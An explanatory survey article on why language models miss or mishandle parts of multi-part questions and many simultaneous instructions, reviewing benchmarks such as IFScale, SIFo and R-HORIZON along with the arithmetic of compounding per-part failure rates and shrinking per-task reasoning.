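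A drop caused by shorter answers isn't necessarily a measurement error. If the baker asks only what would happen to the unrisen dough in the oven, a model might describe the texture, crust and taste, and mention that the loaf would make good breadcrumbs. In the compound reply, it might say only "flat and dense". The baker loses something only if the missing details were useful. Extra words are mostly padding in an answer about where Frankfurt is, but they may be the substance of an answer to a request for suggestions. A fairer test would compare answers of similar length, or have graders judge separately whether each answer resolves its question.

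The extraction step may also have widened the gap. A good compound reply often explains something once and relies on that explanation later. Suppose a model answers the baker's first question by saying that a starter takes days to become active, then answers the third by recommending dry yeast "for the same reason". The whole reply is complete, but the extracted third answer is missing the reason. An answer written alone has to include its own explanation, so the judge would tend to prefer it.

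Together, these problems make the size of the drop uncertain. The direction is easier to believe because it agrees with the batch experiments described earlier, in which no judge compared writing styles.

### Omission, confusion and the wrong language

Hou and colleagues describe three kinds of error and give an example of each. In the first, a model leaves part of the question unanswered. In their example, the model replied to the message about the Roman frontier by saying that the first place mentioned was Frankfurt and where it was, but it didn't name any rivers. The part it did answer was probably wrong too, since the passage mentions Rome before Frankfurt.

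In the second kind, the model confuses related parts. In one example, a passage described four timelines of the Earth's history, each after the first enlarging the most recent part of the one before. The user asked what the second, third and fourth timelines represent, how they are interconnected, and whether they are expansions of the preceding ones. The model wrote a long paragraph that called the fourth timeline an expansion of the first, and never directly answered the last question.

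The third kind of error is answering in the wrong language. Baichuan, a Chinese model, often replied to English messages in Chinese, and the team blames this for most of its low win rates. It scored 3% on evaluation and suggestion in the reasoning subset. Its Chinese replies may well have addressed every part of the question, which is another reason a low win rate doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of omission.

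The paper doesn't report how common each kind of error was or give an omission rate. The team could have produced a rough rate, because the extraction prompt instructed the model to write "None" whenever a reply didn't answer part of the question. Counting those entries by question type would have shown much more directly which types models skip.

### When a later part needs an earlier answer

Three features of compound questions could make models fail even when they can answer every part alone. The simplest is dependence, where the answer to one part depends on the answer to another. Suppose the baker asks, "Which yeast should I use, and how long will the dough need with it?" The model has to choose a yeast and then work out a rising time that fits it. A mistake in choosing the yeast may make the rising time wrong too. If the model says only that either yeast is fine, it must give two times,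 pick a yeast without saying so, or write something vague. Even if it clearly recommends one yeast, it might give a time that suits the other.

*The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is an early test in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. It contains 800 sequences of two to six instructions. In the text modification task, for example, a model inserts a word into a passage, replaces another word in the changed passage, then deletes a third. In other sequences, the model answers questions and revises the text accordingly, solves a maths problem in steps, or follows security rules in which a password may change halfway.

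| Task | GPT-4, single instructions correct | GPT-4, whole sequences correct | Claude 3 Opus, whole sequences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text modification | 51.0% | 42.5% | 34.0% |
| Questions and revisions | 68.1% | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| Mathematics | 95.0% | 91.5% | 92.5% |
| Security rules | 89.7% | 77.0% | 82.0% |

Every model did worse on later steps than on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues note that an early mistake spoils the steps after it, so the decline alone doesn't show that models lose track of later instructions. Because later steps depend on earlier ones, failures also cluster in the same sequences. GPT-4 got 95% of the maths steps right, and the sequences had four steps on average. If steps had failed independently, it would have completed about 82% of the sequences, but it completed 91.5%. So for the same part-level rate, the all-parts rate can be higher when parts depend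 on each other than when they are unrelated.

These models are old. The prompt also required a labelled answer to every instruction, which makes omissions less likely than in ordinary prose. The results are therefore most useful as evidence about wrong answers in dependent parts.

A cleaner way to isolate dependence is to change only the link between two questions. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, did this with pairs of school maths problems. In one pair, the first problem asks how many female unicorns live in Scotland, and the answer, 6, becomes the size of a locker in the second. The second problem asks for the size of another locker, which comes to 48. If a model solves a share *S*₁ of the first problems alone and *S*₂ of the second ones, it should solve about *S*₁ × *S*₂ of the pairs. The reasoning gap is the difference between that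 figure and the actual result:

Δ = *S*(pairs) − *S*₁ × *S*₂

Most models fell below the expected rate, and small, cheap models fell furthest. In four model families, the cheaper model fell short by 2 to 12 times as much as the more expensive one, even though the two often scored similarly on single problems.

Hosseini and colleagues then tested the second problem in three settings: alone, after an unrelated first problem, and after a first problem whose answer it needed. An unrelated problem did little harm. When the second problem needed the first answer, models had trouble even if they had just worked out that answer correctly. They made small slips and overlooked details, although they only had to insert a number and solve a familiar kind of problem.

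Several models also did worse on the first problem when a second one followed, although the first could be solved on its own. They missed words such as "each" or left out a step that "per month" required. In the baker's case, the answer about the cause would be worse because two more questions followed.

In *From A and B to A+B*, Xiao and Zhao (2025) tested 14 models on problems made by logically connecting two maths problems. They found that this simple combination could significantly reduce performance, even though the underlying mathematics stayed the same.

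Reasoning models can work through linked problems at greater length, but they still show the effect. *R-HORIZON* (2025) chains up to sixteen maths problems by replacing a number in each later problem with the previous answer plus a fixed amount. The amount is chosen so that a correct previous answer restores the original number, which keeps each problem as hard as before. A chain counts as solved only if every answer in it is right.

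On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems but only 24.6% of five-problem chains. It would have solved about 51% of the chains if its chance of solving each problem had stayed the same. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, another large reasoning model, came close to its expected rate on chains of AIME 2024 problems (69.2% against about 72%) but fell far below it on AIME 2025 (29.2% against about 67%).

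The links between problems caused few of these failures. *R-HORIZON* separately counts cases in which a model solved the earlier problems but miscalculated the number linking them to the next one. These errors became more common as the chain got longer but remained rare. Mistakes within individual problems increased much faster, and models often stopped before answering all the problems.

The two teams count errors differently, which may explain why this seems to contradict Hosseini's finding that the link itself hurts performance. *R-HORIZON* records a linking error only when the linked number is wrong, whereas most of the slips Hosseini describes came after the model had the right number, while it was solving the second problem. The models also differ. Reasoning models write out far more of their work, so for them the amount of work in one reply may matter more than the links.

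Some compound questions end with a part that depends on all the earlier ones, such as a request for a plan's strengths, its weaknesses and then a recommendation. A model can answer the earlier parts well and still answer the last one badly. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) broke 354 maths problems into intermediate steps and tested six models on the steps and on the whole problems. Depending on the model, there were 33–48% of problems for which it solved every step separately but never the whole problem, even when the prompt listed the steps and their answers. After the team removed likely grading errors, the range was 24–37%.

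In one case, the small model Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts but failed the full problem in all eight, even though it had both answers available. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, solved the same problem in six of eight attempts from the same information. The percentages would be lower for ordinary problems, because the team chose ones that a small model had failed as a whole but could solve in steps. They also cover only questions with a single final answer. For compound questions, the lesson is that a weak final recommendation doesn't necessarily mean the model got the strengths and weaknesses wrong.

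Research on multi-hop questions suggests a possible reason. A language model computes each token in a series of layers, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which a model found the bridge entity correctly but its later layers often didn't use it. This explanation fits best when the model has to do both steps without writing anything down. In a compound reply, the model has usually already written the first answer and can attend to it, but the maths pairs show that this helps less than one might hope.

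### When a pronoun or a missing word hides the question

Within a message, people usually write "it" for something they have already named, or drop words that the previous question makes obvious (linguists call this ellipsis). "Is dry yeast better for a beginner, and for rye?" contains two questions, but the second omits the verb and the things being compared. A model has to identify "for rye" as a separate question and recover the missing words, "is dry yeast better". If it instead treats rye as a detail of the question about beginners, it leaves out the second answer or merges it with the first. It can also identify the second question but fill in the wrong words, and so answer something the user didn't ask.

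Hou and colleagues list ellipsis and unclear references among the reasons compound questions are hard, but they didn't test either one separately. Their messages contain many pronouns, and some are easy to follow. In one message, the user asks what compressions represent, how "they" relate to forces, and when "they" enter the calculation of stress. The message about the Roman frontier is harder because the answer to its second question, "Where is it located?", depends on identifying the first place correctly. The model that wrongly chose Frankfurt therefore got the location wrong too.

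Pronouns and ellipsis also complicate the comparison with separate questions. "Where is it located?" can't stand alone, and the splitting prompt asked for questions that made sense by themselves. If the splitter replaced "it" with a name, the separate question was easier both because it was asked alone and because its meaning was clearer. If the splitter kept the pronoun, the separate question was harder. A better experiment would add a third version that keeps all the questions in one message but writes out every reference in full. Comparing it with the original message would isolate the effect of pronouns and ellipsis, and comparing it with the separate questions would isolate the effect of combining them.

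### When two parts are close enough to merge

In principle, a model is more likely to merge two parts of a question when they share most of their words or much of their answer. In the message about the timelines, "How are they interconnected?" and "Are they expansions of the preceding timelines?" are almost the same question. One sentence saying that each timeline expands the most recent part of the one before would have correctly answered both. The model's reply failed because it described the wrong relation and gave no clear yes or no.

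Merging may happen because a model's answer to one part already contains many of the words that an answer to the neighbouring part would contain. Moving on to the next topic may then be the most natural continuation. Hou and colleagues similarly suggest that neighbouring questions and answers can draw a model towards earlier context and away from questions it hasn't answered. There is no direct evidence from inside a model for either explanation.

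There is better evidence that instructions in one prompt can interfere with each other. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which Llama 3 70B was told to delete the word "the" from a passage. It also deleted "film", a word that was in the next instruction but not in this one. In another case, a model told to change a password to "cosmos2024" instead changed "galaxies" to "cosmos" in a list of exhibits. The researchers link the first error to earlier findings that open models may rely more on surface words than on meaning, and attribute the second to associations the model learned in training.

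If surface words matter that much, a model should be more likely to miss one of two questions when both are about the same thing. Hypothetical messages would be a good place to check this because their branches often differ by a single word. Someone who asks what to do if an event succeeds and what to do if it fails could get one paragraph of general advice on running events. Similarly, a model asked to compare two options and then choose one can describe both at length without choosing. Compound-QA contains 300 messages of each type, so researchers could count how often these omissions happen without writing new questions.

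## Why more parts mean more failures

Adding a question to a message makes a complete reply less likely, even if the new question doesn't make the others any harder. Suppose a model answers each part adequately with probability *p*, and success on one part has no bearing on success on another. The chance that all *n* parts succeed is then:

P(all) = *p*ⁿ

| Chance of success per part | 3 parts | 6 parts | 10 parts |
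|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |

When *p* is 95%, the part-level rate is 95% in every column, but the all-parts rate falls from 86% to 60%. This drop can happen without the model being overloaded or confused.

The formula doesn't hold if failures tend to occur together. If a model either answers every part well or answers none of them well, the all-parts rate stays at 95% however many parts there are. If instead no reply contains more than one failure, the all-parts rate falls to its minimum of 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), which is 85% for three parts and 50% for ten. The rates for independent failures, 86% and 60%, are already close to these minimums, so for short messages with mostly reliable parts, correlation between failures can raise the all-parts rate a lot but can lower it only slightly.

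The formula also gives the wrong answer if *p* falls as parts are added. If a model succeeds on 95% of questions asked alone but on 85% of questions asked in groups of ten, it completes about 20% of the groups rather than the roughly 60% that a *p* of 95% would give.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring *p* for questions asked alone and under load, as part of a compound question. If the rate for single questions, raised to the power *n*, matches the all-parts rate, multiplication is enough to explain the failures. If only the rate under load matches when raised to that power, the extra parts have made each part less reliable. If the all-parts rate is higher than the rate under load predicts, the failures are probably clustered.

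### Up to ten instructions at once

Harada and colleagues measured all the necessary rates in the writing test described earlier, which has one to ten instructions per text. Each of the two predictions in the table is a model's average rate raised to the tenth power.

| Model | One instruction, alone | Each instruction, among ten | All ten, predicted from the rate alone | All ten, predicted from the rate among ten | All ten, measured |
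|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 74% | 39% | 5% | 4% |

The success rate measured with ten instructions together predicts the result well, while the rate measured with one instruction alone gives a prediction that is much too high. Harada and colleagues did a more careful version of this calculation, multiplying the separate success rates of the instructions in each prompt. For ten instructions, their predictions were off by an average of 34 percentage points using rates measured alone, and by 2 using rates measured among ten. The decline therefore happens both because each instruction becomes somewhat less reliable when given with others and because multiplying the rates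 turns that modest loss into a large one. Correlation between the instructions' outcomes seems to matter little here.

The number of instructions predicts the success rate well, even without any information about what the instructions are. Harada and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve (a logistic regression) to the success rates, using only the instruction count as input. Its predictions for new combinations of instructions were off by 2 to 6 points on average. Predicting beyond the counts used for fitting was harder. A curve fitted to prompts with up to nine instructions missed the success rate for ten by 3 points, but one fitted to prompts with up to five missed it by 15.

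A second test by the same team added up to six style rules to small Python programming tasks, and two of its results show how averages can mislead. GPT-4o followed 93% of the rules when given one at a time and 94% when given six. It followed all six in 68% of its programs, almost exactly the 69% expected from multiplication (0.94⁶), so the number of rules alone accounts for its decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed 80% of the rules when given six. The same calculation gives an all-rules rate of 26%, but the measured rate was 1%.

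This happened because Claude kept failing the same rule, which was to keep lines under 79 characters. It followed that rule in 97% of programs when it was the only one, but in just 2% when there were five others. When parts differ in difficulty, the chance of getting them all right is the product of their separate chances, *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, so one factor near zero brings the whole product near zero. The programs kept working about equally well as style rules were added, so the extra rules made Claude worse at meeting some requirements but not at the main task.

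### Why each instruction becomes less reliable

The line-length result could mean that Claude lost track of the rule, or that the six rules together made a harder task. *Instruction Capacity* uses this example to argue that such data can't show which explanation is right. Harada and colleagues excluded contradictory instructions, but compatible instructions still apply to the same text, and each one narrows the choices left for the others. For instance, a text can have at least 400 words and no commas, but writing one is harder than meeting either requirement alone.

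*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) also tested prompts with up to ten instructions and found that tension and conflict between instructions were an important factor in the decline in performance. A score measuring this conflict helped explain how performance changed as instructions were added.

The parts of a compound question restrict each other less than combined instructions do. A good explanation of why the baker's dough failed doesn't limit what the model can write about dry yeast, except by taking up space. The drop in performance on instruction tests may therefore overstate how much adding one ordinary question worsens the answer to another.

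### Harder constraints and correlated failures

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested newer models on more demanding instructions. The test uses 36 kinds of constraint, from including a given word to writing a sentence that correctly reports its own length. Each prompt combines one to twelve of them, and a program checks the result. The study covered fifteen models and made about 370,000 checks in total.

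On average, the models satisfied about 71% of constraints given alone. Each added constraint lowered the success rate for individual constraints to about 92% of its previous level. The chance of satisfying all of them fell much faster. With eight constraints, the models satisfied 41% of individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of replies.

The fitted curve falls by about 31% of its remaining height with each added constraint, so the biggest losses in percentage points come early. This steep but steady decline is much like the curve that simple multiplication produces. Vasileva calls it a phase transition, a physics term for a sudden change such as water freezing, but the fitted curve has no sudden drop.

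GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, met every constraint in more than half of its replies when given up to six constraints, but not when given seven. Claude 4.7 Opus did so with up to five. Twelve of the fifteen models dropped below half at three or fewer. But the constraints are much fussier than ordinary questions, and some models often failed with only one.

The formula can also mislead when applied to pooled figures. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the 5.7% that Vasileva measured. Much of this gap can arise from averaging strong and weak models together. For example, if half the models satisfied 80% of constraints and the other half only 2%, the average would be 41%. But the strong half would complete 17% of the eight-constraint prompts, bringing the overall rate to about 8%. Independence therefore has to be tested separately for each model.

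Vasileva measured the correlation between failures with the coefficient φ, which is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. The average across pairs of constraints was 0.067. If two parts each succeed 95% of the time, a correlation that small would raise the chance of both succeeding from 90.3% to 90.6%. The most strongly linked constraints usually depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a model that wrote the wrong number of sentences failed every constraint that depended on the sentence count.

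In an earlier version of the study, Vasileva also gave ten models an image task in which they had to make selections from computer-generated scenes while meeting up to eight constraints. Failures on this task were strongly correlated (φ = 0.89). A single factor, how accurately a model perceived the scene, accounted for 88% of the variation in joint failures. For models that perceived the scene accurately, performance barely fell as constraints were added.

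Compound questions could fall anywhere between the text and image results. If a baker attaches a photograph and the model mistakes the bread dough for cake batter, all three answers will probably be wrong. If the model interprets the situation correctly but is unreliable on sourdough starters, only the comparison suffers. Parts about a single situation should generally fail together more often than unrelated instructions do.

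Models also had more trouble with constraints they had to track throughout the text, such as an exact number of sentences. They wrote the right number of sentences in every reply when that was the only constraint, but in only 54% of cases across all loads. The figures for including required words were 98% and 80%. Answering part of a question is more like including a word, since the model can do it in one place and move on, but it requires far more content.

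### Hundreds of keywords

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested much higher loads by using required words. In its test, IFScale, a model must write a coherent business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. A program searches for each word, and the score is the share it finds, which makes it a part-level rate. The best of the 20 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included about 69% of the words at the highest load (the paper's summary gives 68%).

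| Model | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline as models are asked to include more words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then dropped (threshold decay). GPT-4.1 lost accuracy at a fairly constant rate (linear decay). GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout fell quickly and then levelled off (exponential decay). All three patterns describe the chance of including each word, so asking for more words must have made each one less likely to appear.

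Small miss rates also compound as parts are added. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.4% at 100 words. If the misses were independent and equally likely for every word, only about one report in five would contain all 100.

The mix of errors also changed as the number of words grew. The program counted a word as omitted if it found no trace of it, and as modified if the report contained a close variant, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability". With 50 words, several models omitted about as many as they modified. With 500, every model omitted far more than it modified, 6 times as many for o3 and 35 times as many for Llama 4 Scout. This is some of the best evidence that heavy load leads models to leave things out rather than do them slightly wrong.

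The task may encourage omissions, though. The model has to fit every keyword into a sensible report, and when given 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so including them all would have taken roughly one keyword for every three tokens. The team also repeated the request when a model refused, produced a bare list or wrote something incoherent. The omissions therefore show what models do when a normal-looking text has too little room for everything, which may also happen when a model gives a short reply to a long message.

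### How the models of 2026 score

Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test with newer models and published the results in a May 2026 blog post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first retested three of the original models and got similar curves, with differences of under 3 points when the models had to include few words and about 10 points at 500 words. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000 words to find their limits.

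GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words when given up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. Some failures did not look like forgetting. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words, but beyond that it sometimes used its entire output on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical.

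No independent group seems to have repeated IFScale with these models, and Arize's tests were small, with 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek. Arize also removed words that triggered Claude's safety refusals. The improvement at 500 words is probably real, because the same method reproduced the older models' results, but the exact limits are less certain.

2026 models look worse in a more controlled experiment. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules, and collected 160 essays per model for each number of rules tested. Five rules appeared in every prompt, including a word-count range, a required closing sentence and an exact number of paragraphs. The rest required or banned particular words. The main measure was the share of essays that broke no rules.

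The table gives this share for three of the models. The figure in brackets is the share expected if the model had followed each rule as reliably as it did when given ten rules.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% (88%) | 24% (77%) | 0% (60%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% (84%) | 31% (71%) | 2% (51%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% (72%) | 12% (52%) | 0% (27%) |

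Multiplication explains most of Gemini's loss between 10 and 20 rules, but less than half of any model's loss by 40. The true shortfall is probably larger than the table suggests, because the added rules were the easier kind. Eliav also checked the five permanent rules separately and found that by 80 rules, almost no essay followed all five. Claude Sonnet 5 had followed the same five in at least 94% of essays when there were only five other rules. Adding more required words made models much less likely to follow the permanent rules, perhaps partly because dozens of required words are hard to fit into an essay of fixed length.

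These results are consistent with Arize's because one measures the share of words included and the other measures the share of perfect essays. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 words still lacks about 50.

### Many easy items and one total

In the keyword and essay tests, meeting one requirement leaves less room in the text for the others. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) avoided this by asking for a single total, such as the number of positive film reviews in a list. They tested sixteen models on eight tasks, with 2 to 2,000 items per prompt. They used only items that every model had classified or solved correctly when given the item alone, so no item was too hard for any of the models.

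Success declined slightly at around 20 to 100 items and fell sharply at higher counts. No model got more than 40% of the totals right at 1,000 items, and all were below 20% at 2,000. The best averages across all item counts were 82% for GPT-5 and 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Part of this collapse may be arithmetic, because one wrong item usually makes the total wrong. Suppose a model handles each item correctly 99.9% of the time, regardless of how many there are. It would get 98% of the totals right for 20 items, 90% for 100, 37% for 1,000 and 14% for 2,000. That closely resembles the reported pattern, even though the model's accuracy on each item stays the same.

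However, the observed errors don't fit such a constant rate. In a version of the test where models also listed their answer for each item, failed attempts averaged from 5.5 wrong items (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 117 (Grok 4 Fast). At an error rate of one in a thousand, a model would get only about two items wrong even in a 2,000-item prompt. So the models must have become much less reliable on some prompts.

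Chen and colleagues then tested whether the number of items or the length of the text caused the failures. Across all prompts, success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with length. Since more items usually mean more text, they also compared prompts with the same number of items but different lengths, and the relationship between length and success almost disappeared. Padding each item with irrelevant sentences, which more than doubled its length, also made little difference. For compound questions, this suggests that a long background story is less of a problem than additional questions, at least when the story is easy to separate from them.

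Omissions were rare in this test. Of 4,620 attempts with itemised answers, 171 stopped before the end of the list, and almost all of those involved lists of 500 items or more. The itemised format probably explains the contrast with IFScale, and it may also have helped in the earlier sentence-labelling tests.

In the test, a total that is off by one counts as a complete failure, which is an important limit on its use as a model of compound questions. A person who asks three questions doesn't need the answers added up, and two good answers are still useful if the third is wrong.

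### Measuring capacity with word swaps

*Instruction Capacity*, published in October 2026, is an attempt to measure load without the complications of coherent writing. The model receives a text of meaningless word sequences and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. If the rules change "stone" to "river" and "lamp" to "chair", the model must turn "lamp cup stone" into "chair cup river".

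Such a rule is atomic, meaning that it contains no smaller requirements and the model either makes a replacement correctly or doesn't. A ban on commas isn't atomic, because it applies to every sentence and one slip breaks it. The rules are also independent, since replacing "stone" correctly doesn't make it harder to replace "lamp". A text can therefore contain more rules without the task becoming more intricate, so any loss of accuracy comes from the model's difficulty handling many rules at once.

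Failures can be related even when the tasks are independent. For example, a model might lose its place and get a whole series of replacements wrong. The design makes such errors detectable because a program records the correct word and the applicable rule at every position. These records also make it possible to estimate the separate effects of the number of rules, the length of the text, the share of words that need replacing, and the positions of the rule and the word.

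The study defines a model's instruction capacity as the number of rules it can handle while making a given share of replacements correctly. It estimates from about 642,000 replacements that GPT-4o mini can handle 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy. The capacity fell to 18 or 19 when the share of words to be replaced was at its maximum. The load therefore depends on both the number of rules and how often the model has to apply them.

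Even with a capacity of 37 rules, the model would make all 37 replacements correctly only about 15% of the time if each rule applied once and errors were independent. The capacity of 37 is also specific to this kind of task. In IFScale, where the same model had to work a list of words into a sensible report, it included 94% of the words when there were 10 and only 66% when there were 50. Its accuracy therefore fell to around 95% at around 10 words, compared with 37 rules in the replacement task.

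GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones would probably have higher capacities. The method remains useful because it produces a capacity estimate with a margin of error, which researchers could compare across models. A similar test for compound questions would need parts of equal difficulty whose answers don't constrain each other. Short factual questions about unrelated subjects would nearly meet these requirements, but they would leave out the shared context that makes many real messages difficult.

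### What this means for three to six parts

Three to six questions are few by the standards of these tests. Most models in IFScale included at least 98% of the words when asked to include ten, and Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten of Eliav's rules in 94% of its essays. A current model is therefore unlikely to lose track of six clearly stated questions just because there are six.

Even a small chance of skipping each part adds up. Suppose the chance is 1%, which is about the highest rate consistent with Mohammadi's pilot for questions whose answers are in the material provided. If the skips are independent, about 3% of three-part messages and 6% of six-part messages would get an incomplete reply. Few users would notice a pattern at that rate, but a service handling a million six-part messages would send about 59,000 incomplete replies.

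The difficulty of the hardest part usually matters more than the number of parts. If a model has a 50% chance of answering one question well, adding five easy questions with a 99% chance each lowers its chance of answering all six well only from 50% to 48%. Removing the easy questions would barely help, but answering the hard one more reliably could nearly double the chance.

Several hard parts together are different, because each can make the others less reliable. In the olympiad batches described earlier, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy per problem fell from 82% when problems were given alone to 31% when they were given in groups of five. If failures are independent, that cuts its chance of solving all five from about 36% to about 0.3%. Five is a small number for a model that can keep track of a hundred keywords, so the number of problems can't by itself explain the drop. More likely, each hard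 problem needs a lot of reasoning, and a model does less for each one when it has several to solve.

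## How a model divides its effort between the parts

A reasoning model that gets several questions at once writes less reasoning about each than it would if asked that question alone, even when it has plenty of room for more. Li and colleagues call the amount of reasoning per question an implicit thinking budget, because nobody has set a limit. Their October 2026 study measured how fast this budget shrinks as the number of questions grows. The cut is roughly the same for all questions but harms only some of them.

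### Counting the reasoning for each question

For the main test, the researchers chose tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts when given each one alone, then combined 3, 6, 10 or 20 of them in one prompt. They skipped the 20-task prompts for the two sets with the longest reasoning. They ran the single tasks again to get the baseline, so that lucky successes during selection couldn't inflate it.

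Li and colleagues measured how much reasoning each task received by giving the tasks tags (Q01, Q02 and so on) and telling the model to write the tag whenever it turned to that task. Every token after a tag counts towards that task until the next tag appears, so the method still works if the model leaves a task and comes back to it. No tag marks the end of the reasoning on the last task, so the researchers made that task an ungraded dummy question.

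When the questions were tagged, the models mentioned every task, if only briefly, in 99.5% of their reasoning traces. The main exception was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which did so in only 61.5% of its traces on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

### How fast the reasoning shrinks

The share of its reasoning that a task keeps roughly follows a power law, a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens:

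*T*(*k*) / *T*(1) ≈ *k*ᵐ

Here *T*(*k*) is the number of reasoning tokens a task gets in a prompt with *k* tasks, and *T*(1) is the number it gets alone. If *m* were 0, each task would get as much reasoning as it does alone. If *m* were −1, all the tasks together would get only as much reasoning as one task does alone. The median *m* across models and tests was −0.54, about halfway between the two.

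| Tasks in the prompt | Reasoning left per task | Total reasoning, compared with one task alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 38% | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 29% | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 20% | 4.0 times |

The last column assumes that all the tasks need about the same amount of reasoning. It shows that the model reasons more on a longer prompt, but not enough more to match the number of tasks. *DialogueReason* (2025) reports the same pattern in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. As the number of joined questions rose from one to ten, the model's total reasoning generally got longer, while its accuracy fell.

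Reasoning per task shrinks much faster in some models than in others. For the three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the median *m* was between −0.61 and −0.68. For Qwen3.8 27B, the newest open model in the study, it was only −0.15, so each task in a ten-task prompt still gets 71% of the reasoning it would get alone. The researchers couldn't count reasoning per task for Claude Opus 5, but its total output per question fell by 18% when it answered six GPQA-Diamond questions together. It also wrote very little when it answered them one at a time, so it may have had less to cut.

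Two other studies give a rough check on the median. One, *ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), put up to four questions in one prompt for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. With four questions, each got 47% as much reasoning as it did alone in science, 49% in mathematics and 30% in programming. The formula predicts 47%. The figure was also 47% when a prompt mixed all three subjects, which is relevant to compound questions because their parts often differ in kind.

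*Reasoning Under Constraint* (Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues, 2025) tested the full DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on 13 sets of questions. When the models got fifteen questions at a time, the average reasoning per question fell from 2,950 tokens to 710. That is 24% of the original amount, compared with the 23% given by the formula.

The formula fits less well for two questions. It predicts a cut of 31%, but Deng and colleagues measured cuts of 48% and 51% in two models on maths problems. Li and colleagues didn't test pairs, so their curve may understate the effect of the first added question. The two teams also disagree about the small DeepSeek-R1 model on maths, where Li and colleagues found almost no consistent shrinkage in the tagged reasoning. Dividing a long, wandering trace between separate questions is inexact, so the value of *m* for any one model is only approximate.

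### Why an equal cut has unequal effects

When tasks are combined in one prompt, those that need a lot of reasoning don't lose a larger share of it than those that need little. Li and colleagues grouped tasks by how long the model's reasoning was when it solved each one alone, and no group consistently lost a larger share than the others. A hard task still gets more tokens than an easy one in the same prompt, but tasks differ in how much reasoning they can lose before the answer suffers.

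Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on an easy task that needs 250, and 8,000 on a hard task that needs 5,000, when it gets each task alone. These figures are invented, but the percentage cuts applied to them below are the medians from the study. In a prompt with three tasks, the easy task gets about 550 tokens, more than twice what it needs. The hard task gets about 4,400, which is eight times as much but still 600 too few. With ten tasks, the easy one gets 290 tokens and still succeeds, while the hard one gets 2,300, less than half of what it needs.

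More generally, if a task needs *R* tokens, it has enough as long as

*k* ≤ (*T*(1) / *R*)^(1/|*m*|)

For the easy task, *T*(1)/*R* is 4, so it can share a prompt with up to twelve others. For the hard task, the ratio is 1.6, so it can share with only one other. Real tasks don't have such a sharp threshold, because less reasoning usually makes a mistake more likely rather than certain, but the same ratio should still matter.

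An example from Deng and colleagues shows how much of a model's reasoning can be unnecessary. When they asked the small DeepSeek-R1 model only for 1 + 1, it wrote about apples, fingers, toy cars and a number line before answering 2. When they asked for 1 + 1 and 1 × 1 together, it wrote two sentences on each and got both right.

The same team also trained models on the shortened reasoning from multi-question prompts, keeping only traces that led to correct answers, and then tested the models on single questions. On a set of mixed competition problems, the small DeepSeek-R1 model used 45% fewer tokens and its accuracy stayed at about 92%. On AIME 2025, the advanced olympiad test, Qwen3 4B Thinking used 34% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.1%. Models can evidently omit much of their reasoning, though less of it on the hardest problems.

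### Which questions suffer

Every model was less accurate on GPQA-Diamond questions when they shared a prompt, even though it had reliably solved the same questions one at a time. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when it was given ten questions at once. In most of the tests, fewer than 1% of replies reached the length limit, so the limit doesn't explain these losses.

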